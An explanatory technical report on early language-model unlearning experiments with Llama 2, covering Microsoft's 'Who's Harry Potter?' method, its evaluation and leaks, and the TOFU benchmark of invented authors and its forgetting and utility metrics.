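# Llama 2 as the test model for early language model unlearning

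## What unlearning means, and why Llama 2 was used to test it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some of its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to work from over two decades ago on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier. Unlearning is much harder in large language models, which learn from trillions of words and can produce almost any text.

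Two of the best-known early attempts at unlearning in language models used the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. In 2023 two Microsoft researchers tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books. In 2024 a group at Carnegie Mellon University released TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The unlearned models stopped giving many of the old answers, but other researchers later recovered much of the missing material, sometimes just by asking differently and sometimes by training the models a little more.

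The Microsoft paper *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) uses X for the full training data and Y for the subset to forget. Y is the forget set. The ideal result of unlearning is the model that retraining on X \ Y (X with Y removed) would produce. A model trained that way is called a retain model, and it serves as the reference for successful forgetting. The retain set is the data whose knowledge the model should keep.

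If retraining gives the ideal result, why not retrain? The price is the obstacle. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report that pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model took 184,320 hours of work on Nvidia A100 processors. A single A100 would need about 21 years. The largest Llama 2 took more than nine times as long, and each new deletion request could mean starting over. Eldan and Russinovich put their own forgetting step at about one GPU-hour. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe it as roughly 30 minutes on four A100s, which makes two. Either way the saving is around a hundred-thousandfold.)

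A cheap update of this kind, meant to imitate retraining without the forget set, is approximate unlearning. The term has a strict version. Training involves chance, so retraining yields a spread of possible models, and so does an unlearning procedure. As Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) set out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, the strict version requires, for every set of models τ,

Pr(unlearned model in τ) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in τ) + δ

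If ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads are identical and the unlearning is exact. Small positive values allow a small, known error. But Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all the methods with such proofs were developed for classifiers and similar models, and that the proofs don't carry over directly to text generators. The Harry Potter method and the methods first tried on TOFU have no values of ε and δ, so researchers have to use experiments to find out whether they worked.

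Much of the interest in unlearning comes from the law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still disputed.

The other pressure is copyright. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta, but only because these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. The judge thought that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in most cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) also raise the possibility that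 a model that has memorized a book may itself count as an infringing copy. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, so a company in that position would want to remove the book from the model. Making the model decline to recite the book might not be enough.

### What happens inside the model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (32,000 of them for Llama 2). These raw scores are logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into next-token probabilities:

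p_i = e^(v_i) / Σ_j e^(v_j)

Here v_i is the logit of token i. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the unmodified Llama 2 chat model gives "magic" a probability of 22% and "at" 17%. The probabilities must sum to one, so training that lowers the probability of "magic" must raise that of at least one other token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper and colleagues calculate that 50 tokens at 90% each give a probability of about 0.5%.

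Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token between the input and the logits. The weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine those computations, and Llama-2-7b has about 7 billion of them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset. It uses gradients, which give the direction to adjust each weight to lower (or raise) the model's error on a piece of text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

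### Why Llama 2

Meta (2023) announced Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Touvron and colleagues describe models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They also trained a 34-billion-parameter model but did not release it because they lacked time to red-team it (attack it in search of unsafe behavior). Each released size came in a base version, which continues text, and a chat version with extra training on dialogue and human preferences. Both the Harry Potter work and TOFU used the 7-billion-parameter chat version.

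Anyone willing to give Meta contact details could download the weights. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users copy and modify the trained weights, make derivative works, and redistribute them with a copy of the agreement. A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission, and nobody may use Llama 2 to improve a different language model, but neither restriction hindered unlearning research. Under these terms, Microsoft could publish its altered checkpoint, Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter (the WHP model from here on), and people outside the company could analyze it.

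None of this would have worked with a model available only through a chat window or a paid interface, because this sort of unlearning edits the model's weights. Testing it properly takes nearly as much access. Someone who can only send prompts and read replies has what security researchers call black-box access. With white-box access, meaning access to the weights, gradients and hidden states, a researcher can also check whether an answer survives in the network's internal computations, or fine-tune the model and see how quickly the answer returns. Shankar and colleagues observe that most published evaluations of unlearning assume black-box access. That assumption seems strange for a model whose weights are on the internet.

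Llama 2's size also mattered. The TOFU group ran all of its experiments on two A6000 graphics cards, which a university lab can afford. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), another early paper, includes tests of forgetting copyrighted text on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) still used the 7-billion-parameter chat model for its Harry Potter task, where it compared its method with six others, including Microsoft's. The model was old and rather weak by then, and was presumably chosen mainly because earlier results were available for comparison.

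Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its training data. Touvron and colleagues describe the data as 2 trillion tokens from "publicly available" sources, with nothing from Meta's own products, but they never list the sources. According to the OSAI Index, which grades AI models on openness, their paper gives quite some detail on training methods but none on datasets.

### Harry Potter and the invented authors

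That gap makes the Harry Potter experiment much harder to judge than TOFU. Llama 2 learned about Harry Potter during pretraining, from documents that Eldan and Russinovich never saw. More information about the training data is public now. According to the court's order in the *Kadrey* case, about two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the rest came from places such as Wikipedia, GitHub and two book collections, one of them Books3. In a post on Microsoft's research blog, also titled *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich had already cited reports that the training data included Books3. Books3 contains the Harry Potter novels and novels by one of the two researchers.

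Cooper and colleagues tested how much of these books several models had memorized by giving each model 50 tokens from a book and computing the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For the first Harry Potter novel, the passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 25% of the book in the largest Llama 1 model and 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. In Pythia 12B, which also trained on Books3, they covered 0.4%. These Llama models came before and after Llama 2, but they are roughly ten times the size of its 7-billion-parameter version, and smaller models memorize much less. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 may therefore remember little of the novels word for word, but it plainly knew the story. Eldan and Russinovich report that even a prompt as generic as "When Harry went back to school that fall" led it to write a detailed story set in Rowling's world.

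Meta could in principle pay to train the retain model for this case, but it would still have to decide what Y is. If Y is the seven novels, then X \ Y still holds the Wikipedia articles, reviews and fan pages, and the ideal model would still name Ron and Hermione. If Y is everything about Harry Potter, someone has to search a large slice of the web for it and decide whether each passing mention counts. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and any choice of where to draw the line is partly arbitrary. Eldan and Russinovich accept that their method may erase more than the books, including what the model had learned from Wikipedia, and suggest training it on the lost material again afterwards.

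The Harry Potter experiment has no retain model, so readers can see that the WHP model has less knowledge than the original but not how much it should have. Eldan and Russinovich came close to a better-controlled test when they also ran their method on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after adding the Harry Potter material to its data. Phi-1.5 without that addition could have served as a rough stand-in for a retain model. The researchers found the results similar to those on Llama 2 and published only the Llama 2 results.

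*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using made-up facts. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on them. The model could not have known about these authors before fine-tuning. The forget set covers some of the authors and the retain set covers the rest, with a clear boundary between them. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of Llama 2 on the retain set alone produces a retain model and takes little time on the same two graphics cards.

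Maini and colleagues also doubt that Harry Potter was a sensible target. They ask what it would mean to forget someone who appears throughout the training data, and they expect real deletion requests to come from private people mentioned in perhaps one article. Their invented authors stand in for such people, but imperfectly. A private person's article appears once among trillions of tokens of pretraining data, while the model learns about the invented authors at the end of training, in five concentrated passes over question-and-answer pairs. That difference might make the invented authors easier or harder to forget, and TOFU alone cannot show which.

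A later benchmark, *MUSE* (2024), used real text that the base model had not seen. For news, it fine-tuned Llama 2 on BBC articles published after the model's release. For the Harry Potter books, it had to use ICLM-7B instead of Llama 2, because ICLM-7B's pretraining data did not include them.

### Suppression and removal

Unlearning can mean either suppression or removal. In suppression, the model stops producing the targeted knowledge, but some method can still recover it. In removal, no test can recover more of the knowledge from the model than from a model that was never trained on it.

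The unlearned model has to be compared with a retain model, which never saw the data, because even the retain model does not score zero. It will sometimes guess correctly what kind of books an invented author writes. Let s_t(M) be the amount of forgotten material that test t extracts from model M. The knowledge has been removed only if s_t(unlearned model) ≤ s_t(retain model) for every t. If ordinary prompts extract nothing, but some other test extracts more from the unlearned model than from the retain model, the knowledge was only suppressed. Shankar and colleagues use three levels, with a middle one for knowledge that has weakened inside the network but not disappeared. This report counts it as suppression because the knowledge can still partly return.

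One successful extraction proves that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Failed extractions make removal more believable but cannot prove it, because removal means that no possible test, including those not yet invented, could recover the knowledge.

Ordinary prompting is an especially weak test of unlearning. Chat programs often print the most probable token at each step. If unlearning lowers "Ron" from 90% to 30% and raises "Sarah" to 31%, the model will answer "Sarah" every time, and anyone reading the replies will conclude that it has forgotten Ron. Maini and colleagues warn of a similar "illusion of forgetting", in which the printed answer becomes wrong while the right one keeps its old probability. Training a model to reply "I do not know the answer" creates the same problem, because the reply doesn't show whether the fact is still there. The training may also have changed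 the response to one wording of a question but not to others.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements give an idea of how strongly a model can retain a passage that users are unlikely to see. They ran Llama models on a novel published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no 50-token passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ percent. If unlearning cut the probability of a memorized passage to one in ten thousand, a user could chat with the model for weeks without seeing it, but the passage would still be at least a hundred billion times more likely than text the model had not been trained on.

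Eldan and Russinovich knew their evidence was the weaker kind. They had judged the WHP model mainly by its completions of 300 prompts, with a smaller check on token probabilities, and they wrote that such tests could miss more adversarial ways of extracting information. They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. They put the model online and invited people to recover what they had tried to erase.

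## How Microsoft researchers unlearned Harry Potter from Llama 2

Ronen Eldan of Microsoft Research and Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, announced their method on 4 October 2023, eleven weeks after Meta released Llama 2. According to MediaPost's *How Harry Potter At Hogwarts Helped Microsoft AI Researchers Prove A Point*, Russinovich told Bloomberg that they chose Harry Potter so that other people could easily check the result. Even people who have never read the books know a few characters they could ask the model about.

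### Why they didn't just reverse the training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token in a passage more probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), which makes each token less probable. The TOFU group later tested this method too. Eldan and Russinovich got poor results with it on Harry Potter, and they use two example sentences to explain why.

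In one example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is". Someone who hasn't read the books could guess that the next word is "Harry", because the name appears at the start of the sentence. Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" would mostly damage its understanding of the phrase "my name is". Predicting most words in a novel likewise requires knowledge of English rather than of the story.

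The other sentence is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The original model gives "Ron" and "Hermione" a combined probability of almost 100%. A reversed loss starts slowly here, because each training step changes a token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. At p = 0.99, the change is a hundredth of its maximum. If the probability of "Ron" eventually falls, "Hermione" becomes the most likely token.

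Reversed training can leave the model's knowledge of the books in place, as a hypothetical example shows. After the words "Harry turned around and saw", a model might assign logits of 10 to "Ron", 9 to "Hermione" and 6 to "her". If only these three tokens matter, the softmax gives them probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. If reversed training then lowers the logit of "Ron" to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, "Hermione" rises to 95% and "her" only to 5%, so the most likely next word is still a character from the books.

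So a penalty isn't enough, and the model also needs something suitable to predict in place of "Ron". For every position in the books, Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict next, which they called the generic prediction. Once they had these predictions, they could teach them to Llama 2 with ordinary fine-tuning.

### The reinforced model

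Nobody had a copy of Llama 2 that had never read Harry Potter, so the generic predictions had to come from somewhere else. The researchers first went in the opposite direction and fine-tuned Llama 2 on even more Harry Potter. The result, which they call the reinforced model, continues even a neutral opening such as "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. If a token's logit is higher in the reinforced model than in the original (baseline) model, the token probably has something to do with Harry Potter. They therefore subtract a multiple of the increase:

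v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is the list of logits for all possible next tokens. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5. The token with the highest generic score becomes the label that fine-tuning teaches the model to predict.

Here is the invented example again, now with a reinforced model that raises both names by 2:

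| Token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 11 | 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 |
| her | 6 | 6 | 6 − 5 × 0 = 6 |

Both names' scores drop below that of "her", which becomes the label. The ReLU matters because reinforcement also lowers some logits. If the logit of an irrelevant word fell from 4 to 3, plain subtraction would raise its score to 4 + 5 = 9, above that of "her". With the ReLU, its score stays at 4.

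The method fails when reinforcement doesn't raise a logit that it should. If the logit for "Ron" stays at 10 in the reinforced model, its generic score is also 10, and the label is "Ron". Fine-tuning would then train the model to give the answer it was supposed to forget. This can easily happen when a prompt is already full of Harry Potter names, because the original model then gives its answer such a high probability that further training on the books hardly changes it. The reinforced model may also have learned the books well enough to predict that Harry is about to see Hermione in this scene, and so give "Ron" no increase.

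### Replacing the names

Eldan and Russinovich showed GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list the names and expressions specific to the books, with a more ordinary substitute for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", and Harry and Ron became Jon and Tom. The combined lists form a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. The researchers call the original expressions anchor terms and the substitutes generic translations.

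They then replaced the anchor terms in the books with their translations and ran the original Llama 2 on the result. The phrase "Jon studies" doesn't make "magic" a likely continuation. They used the model's predictions for the translated text as labels for the untranslated text, so fine-tuning teaches the model to continue "Harry Potter studies" as it would have continued "Jon studies".

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic", so the fine-tuning text keeps all its original names and only the labels change. Giving "Harry" the internal representation of "Jon" would leave the knowledge in the model, and a user could get at it by swapping the names in the prompt.

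The final method combines the dictionary with the reinforced model. The formula stays the same, but v_baseline now comes from the original model reading the translated text, while v_reinforced comes from the reinforced model reading the original text. This fixes the earlier example that failed. Suppose the logit for "Ron" is only 3 in the translated passage, where nothing suggests him, but still 10 in the reinforced model. Its generic score is then 3 − 5 × (10 − 3) = −32, so "Ron" is no longer the top prediction, even though reinforcement alone did not raise its logit.

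In a sample of the finished training data, where the book has Hermione clutching at "Ron", the label is "her". Where characters direct their "wands" into every corner, the label is "gaze".

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, offer a theory of why replacing names works. They treat the facts about a person as a hidden influence on both the text so far and the text that follows. To cancel the influence, they imagine many worlds in which the facts about that person are different, and average the predictions across them:

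p(y | do(x)) = Σ_e p(y | x, e) · p(e)

Here x is the text so far, y is the next token, and e is one possible set of facts about the person. The notation do(x) means that someone has set the text by hand, so it gives no evidence about which facts are true. Microsoft's method uses only one e, in which Harry has whatever life Llama 2 would invent for someone named Jon. Liu and colleagues average over several replacement names, which they find makes the unlearned model fabricate less.

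### Keeping the names consistent

Replacing the names creates a new problem. If the book has Harry say, "Hi, my name is Harry," the speaker in the translated version is Jon, so the model predicts that he will call himself Jon. When that prediction is used as the label for the original text, the model learns that a boy called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way produced inconsistent text.

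To address the problem, they counted only the first appearance of an anchor term in each block of text toward the loss. They also lowered the logits for the translations of any terms that had already appeared, which makes "Jon" less likely to become a label after the text has mentioned Harry. One drawback is that the training leaves out many mentions of the main characters.

Liu and colleagues think the method was missing a step. After getting a prediction for the translated text, they move the probability of "Jon" back to "Harry", so the label still describes Harry, but with different facts. They report that without this step, models suddenly change the subject mid-passage. Their solution seems cleaner because it corrects the bad labels, while the patch mostly avoids them.

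A name and its replacement may have different numbers of tokens, so the program has to track which positions in the translated text correspond to which in the original. Llama 2 also splits "Harry" into tokens differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

### The training run

The forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the books and 1 million tokens of synthetic text about them, such as discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. To make the reinforced model, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on this material three times, in blocks of 512 tokens, with a learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) of 3 × 10⁻⁶. For the unlearning run, they went back to the original chat model and trained it with the generic labels for two passes over the data, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

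The researchers' figure of one or two GPU-hours probably covers only the unlearning run. Microsoft's model card, the information sheet for the released model, lists the training time next to the 120 unlearning steps and gives no separate figure for the three passes that made the reinforced model or for producing the labels.

Some of the other published numbers are hard to reconcile. The stated batch settings give 65,536 tokens per step, so two passes over 3.1 million tokens should take about 95 steps. The paper reports results for up to 120 steps and says roughly 150 are enough, while the model card lists 4 million tokens for the run. According to the card, the released model was trained for 120 steps, but the benchmark scores on the card are identical to the paper's scores at 80 steps. These discrepancies don't change the results much, but they make the model harder to reproduce exactly.

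### How Familiarity works

Eldan and Russinovich needed a number for how much Harry Potter was left. They took 300 random passages from the books, each about 300 words long, and had GPT-4 turn each one into an unfinished sentence that a fan would complete differently from a stranger. Some of the prompts name characters openly and others only hint, for instance with a scar or a three-headed dog. The model completes every prompt, and GPT-4 gives each completion a grade:

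- 3 for names or other details that are unique to Harry Potter
- 2 for typical themes, such as wizards, when nothing in the prompt suggested them
- 1 for something that could be a lucky guess
- 0 for no sign of familiarity

Only grades 3 and 2 count, and a 3 is worth five times as much as a 2. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, write out the calculation. With n₃ and n₂ as the numbers of completions with each grade, and N as the number of all completions,

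Familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2 · n₂) / N

The score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers used GPT-4's grades to search for good settings, but because GPT-4 graded inaccurately, they inspected the final model's completions by hand.

The grader ignores anything already in the prompt, which is sensible but makes the scores low. Lynch and colleagues give an example in which Ron's spell goes wrong and the original Llama 2 continues with Hermione shrinking and Ron looking shocked. The passage would fit in the books, but it adds no names or details from them beyond those in the prompt. This helps explain why the original model scored only 0.290 despite its extensive knowledge of the series.

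The score doesn't measure accuracy either. Under the grading instructions, a model that named Snape and Voldemort as Harry's best friends would apparently get a 3. The test also never presents a list of answers, so a model gets no credit for being able to pick the right one from a list. Lynch and colleagues argue that Familiarity especially favors this unlearning method, since a high score requires the specific vocabulary that the method trains the model to avoid.

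The researchers used a second score based on probabilities. For 30 of the prompts, they sorted the likely next tokens by hand into ones specific to Harry Potter and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the specific tokens, averaged over the prompts. It can detect knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answer, but 30 prompts is a small sample, and each tests only one token.

### What changed in the model

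Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 steps. If Eldan and Russinovich used the formula above, the original model scored 87 out of a possible 300 points and the unlearned model about 2. Two completions with an unmistakable Harry Potter detail would add up to 2 points, as would ten that only mention wizards in passing. The probability-based score fell from 0.244 to 0.006.

Most of the fall in familiarity came within the first 20 steps, which brought it down to 0.040. Such a quick change at a low learning rate gives some reason to question how deep the forgetting went.

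The unlearned model's answers on the model card are often funny. One answer gives Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon", and another has Ron and Hermione going to the park to play basketball. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model describes him as a British actor, writer and director in one sample and as a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes in another.

In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich attribute these fabrications to Llama 2's tendency to make something up when given an unfamiliar name. That is probably part of the cause, but the method also trains the model to invent details confidently, because the training labels are predictions about a made-up Jon. Liu and colleagues reduced the fabrications by using better labels, which suggests that the method is partly responsible.

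The paper also tracks how the probabilities of single tokens changed. The original model favored "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", but the probability of that word fell while those of "at", "the" and "law" rose. The appendix has figures for four more prompts. Llama 2 often splits names and longer words into several tokens, so the table shows the rest of the word in brackets.

| End of the prompt | Next token | Original | 20 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps |
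|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "finally tell Professor" | D[umbledore] | 72% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| | N | 0% | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| "run by goblins, which every wizard knew as the" | Gr[ingotts] | 76% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| | Academy | 0% | 0% | 19% | 25% |
| "he felt the scar on his" | fore[head] | 100% | 68% | 36% | 19% |
| | hand | 0% | 7% | 32% | 62% |
| pictures "unlike any muggle newspaper because they were" | moving | 46% | 11% | 2% | 2% |
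| | in | 23% | 32% | 55% | 70% |

For the scar, the model's most probable answer was "hand", so someone who looked only at that answer would conclude that the model had forgotten. But "forehead" still had a probability of 19%. A model never trained on the books would also give "forehead" some probability, because people do have scars there. Without a retain model, there is no way to say how much, or whether 19% is too high.

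The zeros also need careful interpretation. For the Dumbledore prompt, the original model's probabilities for "D" and "McG" (the start of "McGonagall") add up to exactly 100%, which would be odd if the figures covered the whole vocabulary. The researchers seem to have cut off the unlikely tokens and rescaled the rest. If so, 0% means only that a token fell below the cutoff, and its true probability might be one in a thousand or one in a billion. That difference matters a lot in judging whether the knowledge was suppressed or removed.

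Both scores also fail to measure whether the model can still recite the books, which matters a great deal for copyright. Neither one gives the model a real passage and checks for the exact continuation. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 2 models generally memorized more of particular books than Llama 1 models of similar size, though less than Llama 3 models. The 7-billion-parameter model may have memorized some of the text verbatim, but the experiment doesn't show whether unlearning removed it.

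### What each part contributed

The researchers tried each half of the method alone. With only the reinforced model, no combination of settings reduced Familiarity by more than "a factor of 0.3", which presumably means about 30%. This version was completely ineffective on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

The anchor terms did much better. Setting α to zero removes the reinforced model from the formula, and with enough tuning this version reached the same Familiarity as the full method. It did more damage elsewhere, as the scores on seven standard benchmarks show (each is the fraction of correct answers):

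| Benchmark | Original | Full method, 120 steps | Anchor terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy (easier school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
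| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The full method lowered benchmark scores by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while using the anchor terms alone lowered them by 3.1. So the dictionary of anchor terms accounts for most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model reduces the damage. This fits the formula, in which the reinforced model helps identify the tokens that need to change.

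The full method lowered every score, though the losses are small, as the researchers say. The benchmarks also have little to do with Harry Potter. A model could forget everything about other fantasy novels or British boarding schools and still score the same on questions about school science.

The researchers may also have tuned the method to its own test. They used Familiarity to choose their settings, and nothing in the paper indicates that they used a separate set of prompts for the final measurement. The score of 0.007 is therefore probably somewhat too low. When Lynch and colleagues ran the metric on the released model, with GPT-4 as the grader throughout, they got 0.09.

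### Leaks, caveats and release

Eldan and Russinovich looked for leaks of Harry Potter knowledge themselves and found some. When asked for famous fictional schools, the unlearned model still listed Hogwarts first, though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. When asked for the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents, it answered "Mudblood", as the original model had.

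The researchers play these down as Wikipedia-level knowledge. They suspect that the leaks come from material about the wider Harry Potter world, such as merchandise and the theme park, which their forget set didn't cover. That explanation is weak for "Hogwarts" and "Mudblood", because both words are in the novels and so were in the forget set. A more likely explanation is that the training worked best on prompts that resemble the text of the books, and a request for a list of schools doesn't resemble it much.

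The researchers may not have settled what the model should forget. The paper describes the loss of Wikipedia knowledge as an unwanted side effect, but the model card includes that knowledge in what the method was meant to erase. If the model still reveals what Wikipedia says about Harry Potter, that is a failure by the card's standard but harmless or even welcome by the paper's. If the paper is right, though, it's odd that the forget set included a million tokens of synthetic text, some of it written like a wiki.

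Russinovich later worked on a narrower problem with Ahmed Salem, also of Microsoft. Their paper *Obliviate* (2025), which has no connection to the OBLIVIATE method that used Llama 2 for its Harry Potter task, aims to stop a model from reciting the books while leaving it able to answer questions about them. This goal is much easier to define and test. At regular intervals in a memorized passage, the method removes the top prediction from the model's ten most probable tokens and trains the model toward the other nine. Everywhere else, it trains the model to keep its old probabilities. On excerpts from ten well-known books, including the first Harry Potter novel, the longest word sequence shared with the original fell to between 2 and 5 words. But the technique is only meant for ordinary use, and Russinovich and Salem accept that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

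In their 2023 paper, Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that their method might not carry over to other material. Harry Potter is full of invented names and expressions, which made it easy to find the words to replace. A history textbook has few of them, and the material to be forgotten might be an argument or an idea, with no obvious word to swap. The dictionary also relied on GPT-4's existing knowledge of the series, which it wouldn't have for an obscure novel or somebody's private emails. Eldan and Russinovich report that they could still pick out names without such knowledge in early experiments. For unusual expressions, they suggest looking for phrases that are much more frequent in the target text than elsewhere, but they hadn't tested that properly.

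The researchers released the model because they didn't trust their own tests to find everything. Microsoft's *Llama2-7b-WhoIsHarryPotter* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, offers the WHP model under a Microsoft research license. The download includes a 27-gigabyte file with all the model's weights, so outsiders had white-box access. The model card included a warning to expect "a few minor leaks". On X, Eldan asked people to try to break the model by making it produce Harry Potter content, and by the following year *The Boy Who Survived* and Lynch and colleagues had both done so.

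## How TOFU measures forgetting with invented authors

Anyone could test the WHP model, but there was no exact standard for how it should answer. In January 2024, three months after Microsoft's announcement, Maini and colleagues released TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark that provides one. TOFU's questions are about invented authors, so the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them and can train a retain model for comparison.

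### Writing 200 people who don't exist

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 20 questions and answers about each of the 200 invented authors, 4,000 pairs in total. Their first attempt used a simple prompt and produced 50 authors who were very similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, many of them in 1975 or in August. Their book titles often included "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and most of them had been to university and wrote in a "magical" style.

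These habits would have spoiled the benchmark, because Llama 2 may well have picked up similar ones from its own training data. It could then have guessed a birth year or a book title without being trained on that author, so a correct answer would have been poor evidence of memorization.

For the final version, Maini and colleagues picked each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations at random from lists that GPT-4 had written. They took words for the book titles from a dataset of real books on Goodreads, a book review site. GPT-4 then made up a suitable name, an award and the remaining details.

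The benchmark has three levels of difficulty:

| Split | Authors to forget | Questions in the forget set | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 198 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 190 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 180 |

TOFU requires an unlearning method's computing time to be proportional to the size of the forget set. This rules out retraining on all the other authors, although that would be easy here.

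To make the TOFU model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the 4,000 pairs, computing the loss only on the answers. Its ROUGE-L score on a sample of the questions rose from 0.3640 to 0.9849. They also tested Phi-1.5, whose score rose from 0.4399 to 0.8693.

A score of 0.3640 seems high for a model that knows nothing about the authors. The reason is in the formula:

ROUGE-L = (words of the reference answer that also appear in the output, in the same order) / (words in the reference answer)

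One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a model gives the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction", it matches 8 of the 10 words and scores 0.8, even though the answer is wrong.

### Probability and the truth ratio

ROUGE-L only covers the answer that the model prints when it picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding). TOFU's second score is the probability of the correct answer a to the question q, adjusted for its length in tokens, |a|:

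P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

The exponent stops long answers from looking improbable merely because of their length. Ten tokens at 90% each score 0.9.

This score has a weakness too. Fine-tuning makes one particular wording very probable, and unlearning might suppress that wording while the model still favors the same fact in other words. GPT-4 therefore wrote a paraphrase ã of each correct answer, and five wrong answers â that follow the same sentence pattern. The truth ratio compares them:

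R = [ (1/5) · Σ P(â | q)^(1/|â|) ] / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

In the published example, the question is what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in. The paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and one of the wrong answers ends in "Romance" instead. The other genres and all the probabilities below are invented. (The columns add up to more than 1 because the scores are averages per token.)

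| End of the answer | TOFU model | After unlearning | Retain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical Fiction | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Romance | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Fantasy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Mystery | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Horror | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Science Fiction | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average of the wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| **Truth ratio** | **0.50** | **0.90** | **0.90** |

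Before unlearning, the true answer scores twice as high as the average wrong one. After unlearning, the ratio is 0.90, the same as in the retain model, even though the two models' probabilities differ. Maini and colleagues wanted the measure to allow for such differences because two retain models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

A very high ratio would be a bad sign. If the unlearned model had a ratio of 5 on this question, it would be much less likely to answer "Historical Fiction" than a model never trained on Carmen Montenegro, and a user might work out which answer someone had tried to erase.

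### Model utility

A model could forget the target material by forgetting everything, so TOFU also tests what the model still knows. It does this on the retain set, on questions about real authors, and on questions about general world facts. For the last two, the probability score is the correct answer's share of the total probability the model gives to several listed options.

Three scores on three sets give nine numbers. The truth ratio enters as max(0, 1 − R), so that higher is better for all of them. Model utility is their harmonic mean:

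Model utility = 9 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₉)

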